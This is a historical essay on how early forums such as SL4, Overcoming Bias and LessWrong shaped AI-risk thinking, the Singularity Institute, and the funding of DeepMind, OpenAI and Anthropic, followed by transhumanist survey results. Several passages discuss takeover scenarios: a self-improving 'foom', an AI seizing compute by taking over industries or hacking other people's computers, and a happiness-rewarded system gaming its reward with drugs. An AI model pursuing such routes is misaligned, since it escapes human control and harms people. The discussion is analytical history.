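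Yudkowsky later decided that he hadn't yet faced this difficulty. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls that in 2001 he recommended Friendly AI "just to be sure", and didn't know whether a superintelligence could spend its existence making paperclips. He changed his mind while writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forces a chosen outcome without any thought. He compared this effect with human intelligence and natural selection, and arrived at the idea of an optimisation process, meaning anything that steers the future into a narrow range of possibilities. Such a process could steer towards any outcome. He concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity and filled the space within its reach with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

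Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the change to between 2000 and 2003. Yudkowsky says he can't be sure of the order of events, but he places the change after a paper he drafted in 2002, so 2002 or 2003 seems most likely.

His essay drew a good objection from a reader called Roko, who denied that every mind is an optimiser of this kind. Roko's example was a program that switches a tiny universe between states A and B forever, which no ranking of A against B can explain. Another reader answered that the program maximises a score for alternating. Roko replied that if the score can depend on the whole history of the universe, every possible agent maximises something, so calling an agent a maximiser tells you nothing about it. I think this weakens any claim that a superintelligence must pursue a single goal relentlessly. It doesn't affect the more modest claim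 that intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, which requires only that somebody could build an intelligent machine with bad ones.

### SL4 and the case for regulation

Much of this thinking now happened on a new mailing list, SL4, which opened on 6 February 2000. SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised to rate how startling ideas about the future are. Subscribers discussed superintelligence, transhumanism and threats to human survival, and most of them thought governments should leave AI alone. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found that July, took the same view. *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation with a minus sign in its policy headings.

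In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison disputed the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence's analysis and described three choices for governments. They could ban AI, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in 2000, but people would want the benefits and outlaw projects would continue. They could leave it unregulated, but Hibbard put the chance of unsafe AI in that case close to 100%, since even well-meaning institutions would compromise on safety for mildly selfish reasons. Or they could regulate it, which he called the best of a bad set of options.

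Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the list, had observed that the choice depended on the speed of takeoff. A hard takeoff would leave no time for inspectors, but Hibbard expected a soft one. He thought intelligent machines were probably decades away because nobody was making progress on grounding, the problem of connecting a word such as "horse" to the sight, sound and smell of horses. He expected the singularity to come years or decades after the first intelligent machines, since even a very clever machine would need experience to develop good judgement. He therefore thought regulation could wait until some project made a breakthrough, when frightened voters would demand it anyway.

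SL4 members raised many objections to regulating AI, and Hibbard responded to them. Some thought officials were too stupid to understand AI designs, and he cited the government scientists of the Manhattan Project as a counterexample. Others feared that rules would slow down honest projects and let a reckless one win. Hibbard answered that a secret project would have to hide its large computers and clever staff, while the American government, with a budget of about $2.3 trillion, could fund a safe AI project far beyond any outlaw's means. He said less about countries that might refuse to regulate, calling the problem disturbing and hoping there would be fewer dictatorships by the time it arose.

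I find Hibbard's politics more convincing than his engineering. He wanted regulators to require AI systems to learn to value human happiness, which they would recognise from faces, voices and body language. This would give the machine values before it understood any language, and he thought the Singularity Institute's plan lacked a way to do that. But a machine rewarded for smiling faces would be rewarded for producing them by any means, including drugs. An inspector who approved the design because it valued happiness would have missed this flaw.

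### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question of speed in November and December 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog Hanson had started two years earlier. Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, call the exchange "long-awaited". "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a hard takeoff. The two mainly argued about whether one AI project could improve its own system so quickly that it outpaced the rest of the world.

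In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools often improve one another, but by his count no more than three bursts of such improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

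Hanson also cited a real example, the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that his team use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart's ideas were good, and he had foreseen how computers would be used long before almost anyone else. But the tools never made his team radically productive, even at improving tools, and in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights aren't enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He had said much the same about AI in 1998.

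Hanson then listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. The lead shrinks when competitors buy from one another, share standards or learn one another's secrets. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had become harder to keep secret.

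Yudkowsky accepted the list but thought it left out the main thing, which was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He called this recursivity and used it to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't.

Near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky (2008) sets out his premises in *What I Think, If Not Why*. A well-designed mind would need much less data and computation than a human one, so a single project could supply enough of both. He holds that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, which in turn depends on deep insights. At some stage, probably well before it could write its own textbooks on AI theory, an AI would become able to make strong, sustained improvements to itself, and its abilities would then rise close to the limit of its hardware.

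Yudkowsky expected the takeoff to be quick, but his argument would still hold if it took two years. A processor core that performs two billion steps a second completes about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and nearly 10¹⁹ in a century. Yudkowsky considered that a narrow range. The number of steps a takeoff needs could be almost anything, he argued, so it would be a coincidence if the pace were one people found comfortable. But this counts only the time spent thinking. An AI may also have to wait for experiments to finish or for a factory to make new chips, and thinking faster doesn't shorten those waits.

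A reader raised the more damaging objection that software that learns to run loops more efficiently can speed up its own code this way only once. Yudkowsky replied that he had made the same point about compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine to run. He therefore needed a reason to think that an AI's improvements would keep leading to more improvements, and this is the weakest part of his case. His best precedent, the evolution of the human brain, shows that a better mind can take over the world, but the brain was a product of natural selection, so it isn't an example of a mind redesigning itself.

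Hanson's weakest step was the comparison with Engelbart, whose tools helped people think but didn't think for them. Yudkowsky used this difference in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where he imagined Intel's engineers getting computers from ten years in the future. He guessed that the doubling time for chips would fall from 18 months to about 17, and certainly not to 1.8, because computing power wasn't what held the engineers back. The difference also answers Hanson's second objection from 1998. Faster computers had done little for growth because people still had to do the thinking, and an AI that could do it for them would remove that limit.

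The debate was also about power. Yudkowsky wanted the first AI to take off to be Friendly, with values based on what humanity as a whole would want after full reflection rather than on its programmers' opinions. Hanson replied that many people would still see an attempt to build such an AI as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky thought this was as unfair as calling George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. His plan is fairer to people's interests than conquest would be, but Hanson's complaint was about consent, which nobody would have asked them for.

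Neither man persuaded the other, and they debated again in person in 2011. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report that followed the debate, Yudkowsky says the key issue is the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. This is close to asking for the value of *d*. A forum post, *Why AI may not foom*, adds that an AI might become superintelligent without redesigning itself first, by using computing power gained from taking over industries or hacking into other people's computers.

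### What AI-assisted research can test

AI systems now write code and run experiments for the companies that build them, so part of this argument has become measurable. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears most directly on Yudkowsky's explanation of why faster computers changed so little. If human thinking was the bottleneck, AI research should speed up as AI does more of the thinking, unless advances become harder to find at the same rate.

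Measurements of how quickly AI completes single tasks can overstate how much it speeds up research. Suppose coding takes up half the time of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project now takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast, and the work that isn't coding limits any further gain. Studies of whole research projects, including choosing questions and waiting for computing time, are much better evidence about a takeoff.

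A fast takeoff may not need the deep insights that Hanson doubted and Yudkowsky counted on. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* analyses a feedback loop made up entirely of ordinary improvements in AI software, with no sudden jump in ability. Thousands of small insights would be enough if AI could produce them quickly. Today's language models partly support both men's views. They learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge, but single companies gathered it, as Yudkowsky expected.

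The useful evidence on whether one project will leave the others behind is how long a leading company keeps its lead and how much its rivals learn from it through the leaks and shared standards on Hanson's list. Faster research wouldn't show that one project will pull away from the rest.

The same research matters for Hibbard's proposal, which assumed that outlaw projects couldn't hide their large computers. Many current proposals for governing AI also rely on tracking hardware. Forethought warns that rapid software progress would soon make such measures outdated for the leading developers, so regulators would have to follow the companies' research.

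## How did the forums influence institutes and AI companies?

The early discussion of superintelligence needed no donors because mailing lists cost almost nothing to run. That changed on 27 July 2000, when Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines, its official purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Over the next fourteen years, the institute and the blogs around it found wealthy supporters, some of whom also funded AI companies. Most of these links are documented, but it is harder to tell whether the companies would have turned out differently without them.

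### The Singularity Institute and its Summits

At first the founders meant to build the AI themselves. In 2001 they launched a programming language called Flare to help, but they had cancelled it by 2003. The institute's grants from 2002 to 2004 went to Yudkowsky, according to *SIAI—An Examination*, a review of its tax filings. In April 2003 he told SL4 that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rationality.

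Tyler Emerson became executive director in 2004, and the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area the next year. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, then became an important donor. Between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006, he matched other people's donations up to $100,000, and the appeal raised $200,000 in total. Thiel joined the board of advisers that February, and he and later his foundation kept giving until 2015.

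Kurzweil also joined the institute, first as an adviser and then as a board member. The alliance was odd because Yudkowsky had complained on SL4 that Kurzweil was selling ordinary technological progress as the singularity. Maisonneuve's *The Intelligent Universe*, a magazine report from 2010, explains the alliance as a trade in which Kurzweil gained a link to activists and the institute gained his fame and connections. That is plausible, but the report wrongly names Emerson as a founder of the institute, so its account of the early years may contain other errors.

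The institute held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, about as much as Thiel had matched. More than 900 people came to the 2009 Summit in New York, where the speakers included the philosopher David Chalmers and the mathematician Stephen Wolfram. The institute's staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that the Summits were making a small profit by February 2011.

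Speakers at the Summits didn't have to share the institute's opinions. Ben Goertzel, its former director of research, praised the institute on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben (2010), for inviting people who strongly disagreed with it. The Summits also clearly influenced at least one academic paper. Chalmers wrote in his long 2010 paper on the singularity that the invitation to speak had spurred him to think further about the subject.

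### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Hanson started *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote much of it. His posts there, later called the Sequences, covered probability, common errors of reasoning, the nature of minds, and AI. In February 2009 he used them to start a new site, *LessWrong*, where readers could publish their own posts and vote on one another's.

A mailing list was a poor way to introduce newcomers to a long argument, because new messages soon buried old ones. Blog posts stayed in one place and could link to the posts they depended on, so a reader could start with an essay on probability and reach the essays on Friendly AI some weeks later. Yudkowsky had planned something close to this in 2003, when he hoped that writing about rationality would bring him programmers.

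The Singularity Institute recruited people through *LessWrong*. Its report on 2009 called the site a "key venue" for finding people and said that many participants in its Visiting Fellows Program had first discovered the institute there. *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, a 2010 post on the site, invited readers to apply by email and said that fellows would help at that summer's Summit. Several of the institute's larger donors first came across it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky began publishing online in 2010.

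The blogs also reached GiveWell, a charity evaluator that advises donors. Its readers had repeatedly asked for its opinion of the institute. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) acknowledges that its writer knew about the issue only from the two blogs and from talking to the institute's president, Michael Vassar. A charity evaluator would normally want an independent source, but there were few.

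### Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, is the best-documented case of the forums' influence. He told Edge, an online science magazine, that a lawsuit in 2009 kept him from much of his work at Skype. While looking for something else important to do, he read Yudkowsky's argument that powerful AI would not turn out well by default. He met Yudkowsky that year and began giving money.

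In the winter of 2010–2011 Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, offered to match donations to the institute up to $125,000. This was a large sum for such a small organisation. That February its staff listed salaries for GiveWell totalling $226,000 a year for four full-time employees, of whom Yudkowsky was the best paid at $80,000. The fellows cost another $15,000 a month, bringing the total to $406,000 a year. A fully matched appeal would have raised $250,000, enough to cover more than seven months of these costs.

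Tallinn also took the argument to people who didn't read transhumanist mailing lists. He told Edge that he absorbed the arguments, put them in his own words and used his reputation to get a hearing. In August 2011 he told a physics conference in Copenhagen that AI might wipe people out. In Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a physicist wrote that she wished she had something intelligent to tell him but didn't know much about the topic. Tallinn later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark leads.

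### Karnofsky's critique

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, was much less impressed. In May 2011 he discussed the institute by phone with Tallinn and Dario Amodei, then a young scientist and now the chief executive of Anthropic. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited a paraphrased transcript of the call and continued the argument by email.

Tallinn said the institute's most important contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI. He put the chance of dying in an AI disaster at 10% or more, and compared the search for safety tools to looking for a cure for his own terminal disease. Karnofsky thought it was too early to build such tools, and likened the attempt to designing Facebook before the internet, or even the computer, existed. He also saw few technical accomplishments among the institute's staff, and suggested that if they had unique insights into AI, they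 should be able to sell something useful, such as translation software.

Their most interesting disagreement was about an AI that only answers questions. Karnofsky imagined a program that works like Google Maps. The user gives it a goal, and it predicts what different plans would lead to and reports the results, but never carries out a plan itself. He thought such a program would be dangerous because of what its owner might do with it, so research on making an AI Friendly would hardly matter.

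Tallinn replied that this arrangement would be unstable. Somebody could connect the program to a second, very simple one that repeatedly queried it for the best next step and carried out each answer. If the goal were to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, the result would be a disaster. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you hook it up to the car, which is neither easy nor tempting. Tallinn was right about the temptation, since developers now routinely connect language models to software that acts on their output.

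Amodei had more fundamental doubts. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb, and Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or a very different one, and that the supposed steps for defusing it might set it off. He thought "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they probably wouldn't apply to what actually happened. He also suggested that within a few years a company like Google or Facebook might change everyone's opinion of how intelligent systems work. Something like this did happen when large companies took up neural networks that learn from data, while the institute had been preparing for a program that rewrites its own source code.

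Karnofsky published his critique, "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", on *LessWrong* in May 2012 to explain why GiveWell didn't plan to recommend the institute. He developed the Google Maps idea into a distinction between "tool" and "agent" AI, and argued that the disaster the institute expected depended on many separate assumptions all being true. He also questioned whether the institute was competent. Two former employees had stolen $118,803 from it in 2009, more than Thiel had given in his matching appeal.

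The institute changed considerably in the year after Karnofsky's critique. In December 2012 it announced the sale of the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The critique was not the only cause, because Luke Muehlhauser had become executive director six months before it appeared and is generally credited with making the institute more professional. Karnofsky also did not persuade the institute to change its view of research. In April 2013 it decided to do less public outreach and more mathematics on Friendly AI, work he had expected to become irrelevant.

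GiveWell later published *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a brief overview that found it plausible that machines would do many or all human cognitive tasks this century. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he too had changed his mind about the importance of the risk. Open Philanthropy, the foundation he helped to run, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

Bostrom, who had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, published *Superintelligence* with Oxford University Press in 2014. He had defended its central claim, that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, on the Extropians list in 1998. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014.

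### What the founders of AI companies took

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Legg defines as a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he formed his forecast for AGI around 2001 after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, which would make it very valuable to find algorithms that could use them. He calculated that in the 2020s it should be possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. Legg doesn't mention a forum when he explains this forecast, which was behind DeepMind.

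Shane Legg had ties to the Singularity Institute and to transhumanists, but he rejected the institute's strategy. The institute had given him a $10,000 prize, and on Halloween 2009 he spoke about superintelligence to about 50 people at a transhumanist meeting in London, which Wood (2009) described two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. In a blog post quoted in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, Legg wrote that the institute seemed to trust only a single, centrally coordinated project whose design was provably correct. He thought relying on one project would almost certainly fail. He wanted something like a venture capital firm, which would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress.

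DeepMind's founders got an audience and an introduction to investors from these circles. Hassabis, then 34, spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010, as JPT's *DeepMind and Google* recounts. Alton writes in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders to their first funder, Thiel. Tallinn played a smaller part than people sometimes suggest. In a correction to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that his fund missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

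The most quoted evidence of influence on OpenAI is a 2023 Twitter post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start the company. Altman wrote this more than seven years after the founding. In the same post, he said Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI. Yudkowsky expects AGI to kill everyone, so the post may have been partly a tease.

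A blog post from February 2015 is better evidence because Altman wrote it ten months before OpenAI was founded. He called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject and thanked Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser for reading drafts. He also had a motive that had little to do with any forum. In an email to Musk that May, which became public through a lawsuit, Altman argued that AI almost certainly couldn't be stopped and that it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first.

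Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. He had long moved in these circles, and Legg recalls knowing him since about 2005 and discussing AGI safety with him on and off. But the 2011 call shows that Amodei knew the institute's ideas well and doubted most of them. In 2016 he and five co-authors published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which discussed accidents in ordinary machine-learning systems, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. They wrote that one needn't invoke superintelligence to discuss such accidents productively. The clearest link is again financial, since Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Karnofsky joined the company in 2025, so all three men on the 2011 call now have some connection with it.

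### The case for strong influence

The writer Jon Evans makes the boldest claim in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1* (2022). He traces effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), the AI risk movement, cults and Bitcoin back to Yudkowsky, "a teenage supergenius", joining the Extropians mailing list in the nineties. Max More made a similar claim in a comment on Roots of Progress. Responding to a suggestion that the Extropians disbanded without directly accomplishing much, he wrote that people from the community created Bitcoin and "developed AI and neural nets".

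Both claims go too far. Finney was one of Bitcoin's first users and contributors, but nobody has established who invented it. Neural networks came mainly from university researchers who had no connection with the Extropians. Evans's claim about AI risk is stronger, since Tallinn's account supports it, but tracing the concern through one community leaves out everyone who came to it in other ways.

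The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres focus instead on values. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority). According to a summary by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* examines why AGI became a dominant goal in the field and traces much of the motivation to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. Eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and on this account the builders of AGI have inherited both the dream of a perfected humanity and some of the prejudices. Jaiswal (2025), in another summary, adds that the paper names the billionaires whose money drove the research.

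Gebru and Torres treat the seven movements as one bundle because the same people keep appearing in them. At an event for Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they cited Bostrom's overlapping memberships as an example, along with the offices some of the organisations shared.

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, argues that the futures that technology billionaires promise, such as superintelligence and cities in space, have little scientific support and help justify the billionaires' power. Neither claim depends on whether the billionaires got these ideas from the Extropians.

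*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) is the most careful study in this group. It appeared in the same *First Monday* special issue on AI and power as the TESCREAL paper. Hendrix (2024) discusses that issue with its editors in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. The study examines how people in AI safety produce knowledge and recruit newcomers through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and concludes that these activities sustain a single community with shared values. It opens with the example of a student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, finds the forums, joins a company that builds language models and reads safety papers on the forums in the evening.

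At a Stanford workshop, Ahmed argued that these overlaps had made the community enviably good at building a field and spreading its work, according to Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. This fits the ambition of the Singularity Institute, whose staff wrote, in a text quoted in *SIAI's Short-Term Research Program*, that they had to "boot-strap into existence" a scientific field. However, because Ahmed and colleagues chose to study places where the community gathers, their evidence shows how the forums keep a community going but can't show what share of safety researchers arrived some other way.

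That share also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. People often use "AI safety" to mean only preventing catastrophes caused by future systems. Under that narrower definition, the field appears to have started on the forums, but the broader one also includes many researchers who work on bias and privacy, which have separate histories.

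### Shared membership and other routes

Members of the same groups often disagreed about the main points. Goertzel worked for the Singularity Institute, accepted its funding for his own AI project in 2008, and then publicly rejected what he called its "Scary Idea", that an AGI without a proof of Friendliness would probably destroy humanity. The physicist Giulio Prisco flew from Italy to support the 2009 Summit, according to Maisonneuve, although he had just declared on his blog that he was a singularitarian who didn't believe in the singularity.

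The Extropians still disagree about AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes an online debate on the future of AI held in January 2026 by More, Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky, all veterans of the list. More calls the precautionary principle disastrous, while Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Membership of the list alone therefore cannot explain their views on AI policy.

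Gebru and Torres can answer that they are describing ideologies, not the beliefs of each member. Globaia makes this point in notes to a digest of their paper, and adds that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideas. The defence is reasonable, but it makes the thesis harder to test, because interviews with engineers can't count against it if an engineer can serve an ideology without having heard of it. The claim about funding is much easier to check, and the records of Thiel's and Tallinn's donations support it.

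Another reply is that the worry about AI is older than the forums. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, Good wrote about keeping an ultraintelligent machine under control in 1965, and Moravec predicted in the 1980s that robots would succeed humans. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of catastrophe if machines came to dominate people. The forums therefore didn't invent the problem, but they may still have been how it reached people like Tallinn, who read about it in Yudkowsky's work rather than Turing's or Wiener's.

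Many researchers have also come to the subject through machine learning. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, began warning the public in 2023 after concluding that digital systems might learn better than brains, partly because many copies of a model can share what each one learns. But this route isn't completely separate from the forums. The 2009 edition of the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, discussed Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky, so students could have met the idea in class without visiting a forum.

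### Telling influence from coincidence

The fact that a founder once read *LessWrong* is weak evidence that the forums influenced them. In 2009 someone fascinated by AGI had few other places to read about it, so future founders would probably have found the forums even if the forums had no effect on them. Suppose 90% of founders would have read them if the forums mattered and 70% if they didn't. Learning that a particular founder read them then multiplies the odds of influence by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, which raises a 50% probability of influence to about 56%.

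Dated records of a change of mind are much stronger evidence. Tallinn's account is an example, because he names the writer he read and the year, and his donations came afterward. Legg's account is evidence against the forums' influence on his forecasting, since he traces his belief to a book. Private letters and early business plans from the companies would be especially useful, because people writing at the time had less reason to flatter their friends or simplify the story.

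Unusual details are also evidence of the forums' influence. Scholars work out which manuscript a scribe copied by looking for shared mistakes, since two scribes could easily get the same word right independently. Similarly, a general fear of clever machines could come from Turing or the cinema, but the details in Tallinn's reply to Karnofsky can hardly have come from anywhere but the forums. When Karnofsky asked about a machine that only answers questions, Tallinn worried that it might turn the planet into "computronium", an imaginary material that does nothing but compute, and sent him a link to a *LessWrong* post about badly worded wishes.

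The use of a single word is weaker evidence of influence. Hassabis closed a Google event in May 2026 by saying we are "at the foothills of the singularity", and explained to Semafor, in *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity*, that he meant the era we are in. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter of getting "deeper into the singularity". Both men use a word the lists helped to spread, but Hassabis gives it a meaning that Vinge wouldn't have recognised.

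A survey could settle how researchers came to the subject. It would need to sample staff at AI companies at random and ask when each person first took the risk seriously and what they had just read or heard. Nobody can run such a survey on the companies' founding, because there were few founders and everyone now knows how events turned out.

It remains uncertain what would have happened otherwise. Legg told Patel that DeepMind probably sped up AI somewhat, but that good ideas are often "in the air" and much of the progress would have come before long anyway. If Thiel had said no in 2010, DeepMind might have found another investor within months, or its founders might have gone back to university jobs. Records of which other investors the founders approached, and how those investors replied, would help show which was more likely.

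## What did the enthusiasts themselves believe?

Very few members of these communities founded institutes or companies, and the main evidence about everyone else comes from questionnaires. The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members three times between 2004 and 2007. *LessWrong*, the site Yudkowsky started in 2009, and other groups ran their own surveys. All these samples are self-selected.

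### What transhumanists agreed on

More than 1,100 members answered the association's surveys of 2004 and 2005. One aim was to find ten questions that people could use to work out whether they were transhumanists. Hughes (2007), in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue*, lists the ten that drew the most agreement. In shortened form, they were:

| Question | Yes |
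|---|---|
| Do people have a right to use technology to extend their abilities? | 95% |
| Is it better to embrace new technology than to ban it? | 94% |
| Will progress come from people rather than from God? | 93% |
| Would it be good if people became many times more intelligent? | 92% |
| Does life's meaning come from human responsibility rather than revelation? | 86% |
| Should women have the right to end a pregnancy? | 83% |
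| Does your ethics cover all sentient beings, including artificial ones? | 81% |
| Would it be good if people could live for hundreds of years? | 80% |
| Would you consider uploading if it were the only way to go on as a conscious person? | 78% |
| Should parents be able to have children by cloning, once it is safe? | 76% |

The table lists the ten questions with the most agreement, so it makes transhumanists look more united than they were. None of the ten is about a singularity or whether superintelligence is coming.

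The wording of the uploading question probably raised its score. Someone who thinks an upload would be only a copy can't easily answer it, because the wording implies that the person survives. It's also easy to say you'd consider something when the alternative is death. The 78% is good evidence that the idea didn't repel most respondents, but it doesn't show that they wanted to be uploaded or expected it to become possible.

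Hughes reports that 96% of respondents agreed with at least half of the ten statements, and he offers that threshold as a test of whether someone is probably a transhumanist. It's a poor test because five of the statements, on embracing technology, progress, the meaning of life, abortion and sentient beings, don't mention changing the human body or mind. A secular liberal who likes new gadgets but doesn't want to live past 85 could pass by agreeing with those five alone. Suppose 2% of a country's adults are transhumanists, and 96% of them pass, but so do 30% of everyone else. Then only 0.0192/(0.0192 + 0.294), or about 6%, of those who pass are transhumanists.

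### Religious transhumanists

In the same surveys, 62% of respondents described themselves as atheist, agnostic or otherwise secular, and 24% as religious or spiritual. The rest chose neither or didn't know. The religious group included Protestants, Catholics, Buddhists, pagans, Hindus, Jews and Muslims, each making up no more than 4% of respondents.

Members argued about whether a believer in God could be a transhumanist at all, but many religious members seem to have already accepted the movement's humanism. Of all respondents, 24% were religious or spiritual, and only 7% did not agree that progress comes from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention. Even if that 7% were all religious or spiritual, 17 of the 24 percentage points would remain. So, if the same people answered both questions, at least about 70% of the religious and spiritual respondents agreed.

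Hughes also summarises a 2005 pilot survey of 430 people by the sociologist William Bainbridge. A third of the atheists and agnostics supported scanning and uploading minds, compared with 10–20% of firm believers in God. Both figures are far below the association's 78%, but only about a hundred of Bainbridge's respondents were transhumanists, and he asked whether they approved of the technology rather than what they would do to avoid death.

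Mormons formed the Mormon Transhumanist Association in Utah in 2006. Its *MTA Member Survey Results 2009* (2010) covered religion, science, spirituality and technology. At the end of 2010 the group had 120 members. In that year's survey (Mormon Transhumanist Association, 2011), 77% belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and 77% were theists, though not necessarily the same 77%. The members' mix of political views resembled that of the Extropians. On cultural questions, 51% called themselves progressive and 7% conservative, but on economic questions only 21% were progressive and 35% were conservative.

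The association also stated that all its members supported the Transhumanist Declaration, but this was presumably a condition of joining rather than a survey finding. The membership was so small that one person answering or not answering could change a result by about a percentage point.

### What future did they expect?

The World Transhumanist Association's third survey, from 2007, asked more about what members expected. According to *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008), 90% of respondents were male, and almost a third predicted that emerging technologies would cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Only 46% believed that humans and posthumans would be able to live together in one society.

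Transhumanists who expected upheaval may have joined the movement to make it less dangerous. Their expectations therefore don't support the conclusion of Reynolds, a critic of the movement, that many transhumanists were happy to promote technologies they expected to end badly. "Cataclysmic" was also a poor word for a questionnaire, since some people would take it to mean disastrous and others merely enormous. The respondents outside the 46% could have been unsure, or might have expected posthumans to live somewhere else.

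In July 2012 the Terasem Movement paid for an online survey with 49 questions, which drew 818 respondents in nine days. Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, reports their predictions for the next 50 to 100 years:

- accelerating progress and then a singularity: 56.5%
- slow progress: 25.8%
- expansion through the solar system within 100 years: 13.3%
- expansion through the galaxy within 50 years: 1.0%
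- human extinction within 50 or 100 years: 3.7%

These shares add up to about 100%, so respondents apparently had to choose one. But a singularity could well lead to space travel or extinction, so some of those who chose expansion may also have expected a singularity. The 56.5% is the share who thought a singularity was the best single description of the future.

The respondents' goals were less exotic than their forecasts. Slightly more of them wanted brain enhancement (85.1%) and good health (84.8%) than radical life extension, and 72.3% wanted immortality. More than half were under 30, which surprised Pellissier, who was 60 and hadn't thought people that young worried about death. Respondents were most divided over politics: 32.7% were liberals, 27.4% libertarians and 16.9% socialists. Of the respondents, 41.8% expected a single world government in a hundred years and 20.1% expected no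 government at all.

Pellissier recruited respondents mainly through other people's social media followers. One supporter told 2,798 Facebook friends, 3,480 Twitter followers and 5,732 people on Google+ about the survey, and another had 5,000 Facebook friends and 3,500 subscribers. The editor of another site declined to link to it over concerns about its method and privacy. People who follow prominent futurists are probably keener on the singularity than other transhumanists, so the 56.5% figure is more likely too high than too low. One reader still called the results a "very powerful expert consensus" on what is morally right.

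### Transhumanists who rejected the singularity

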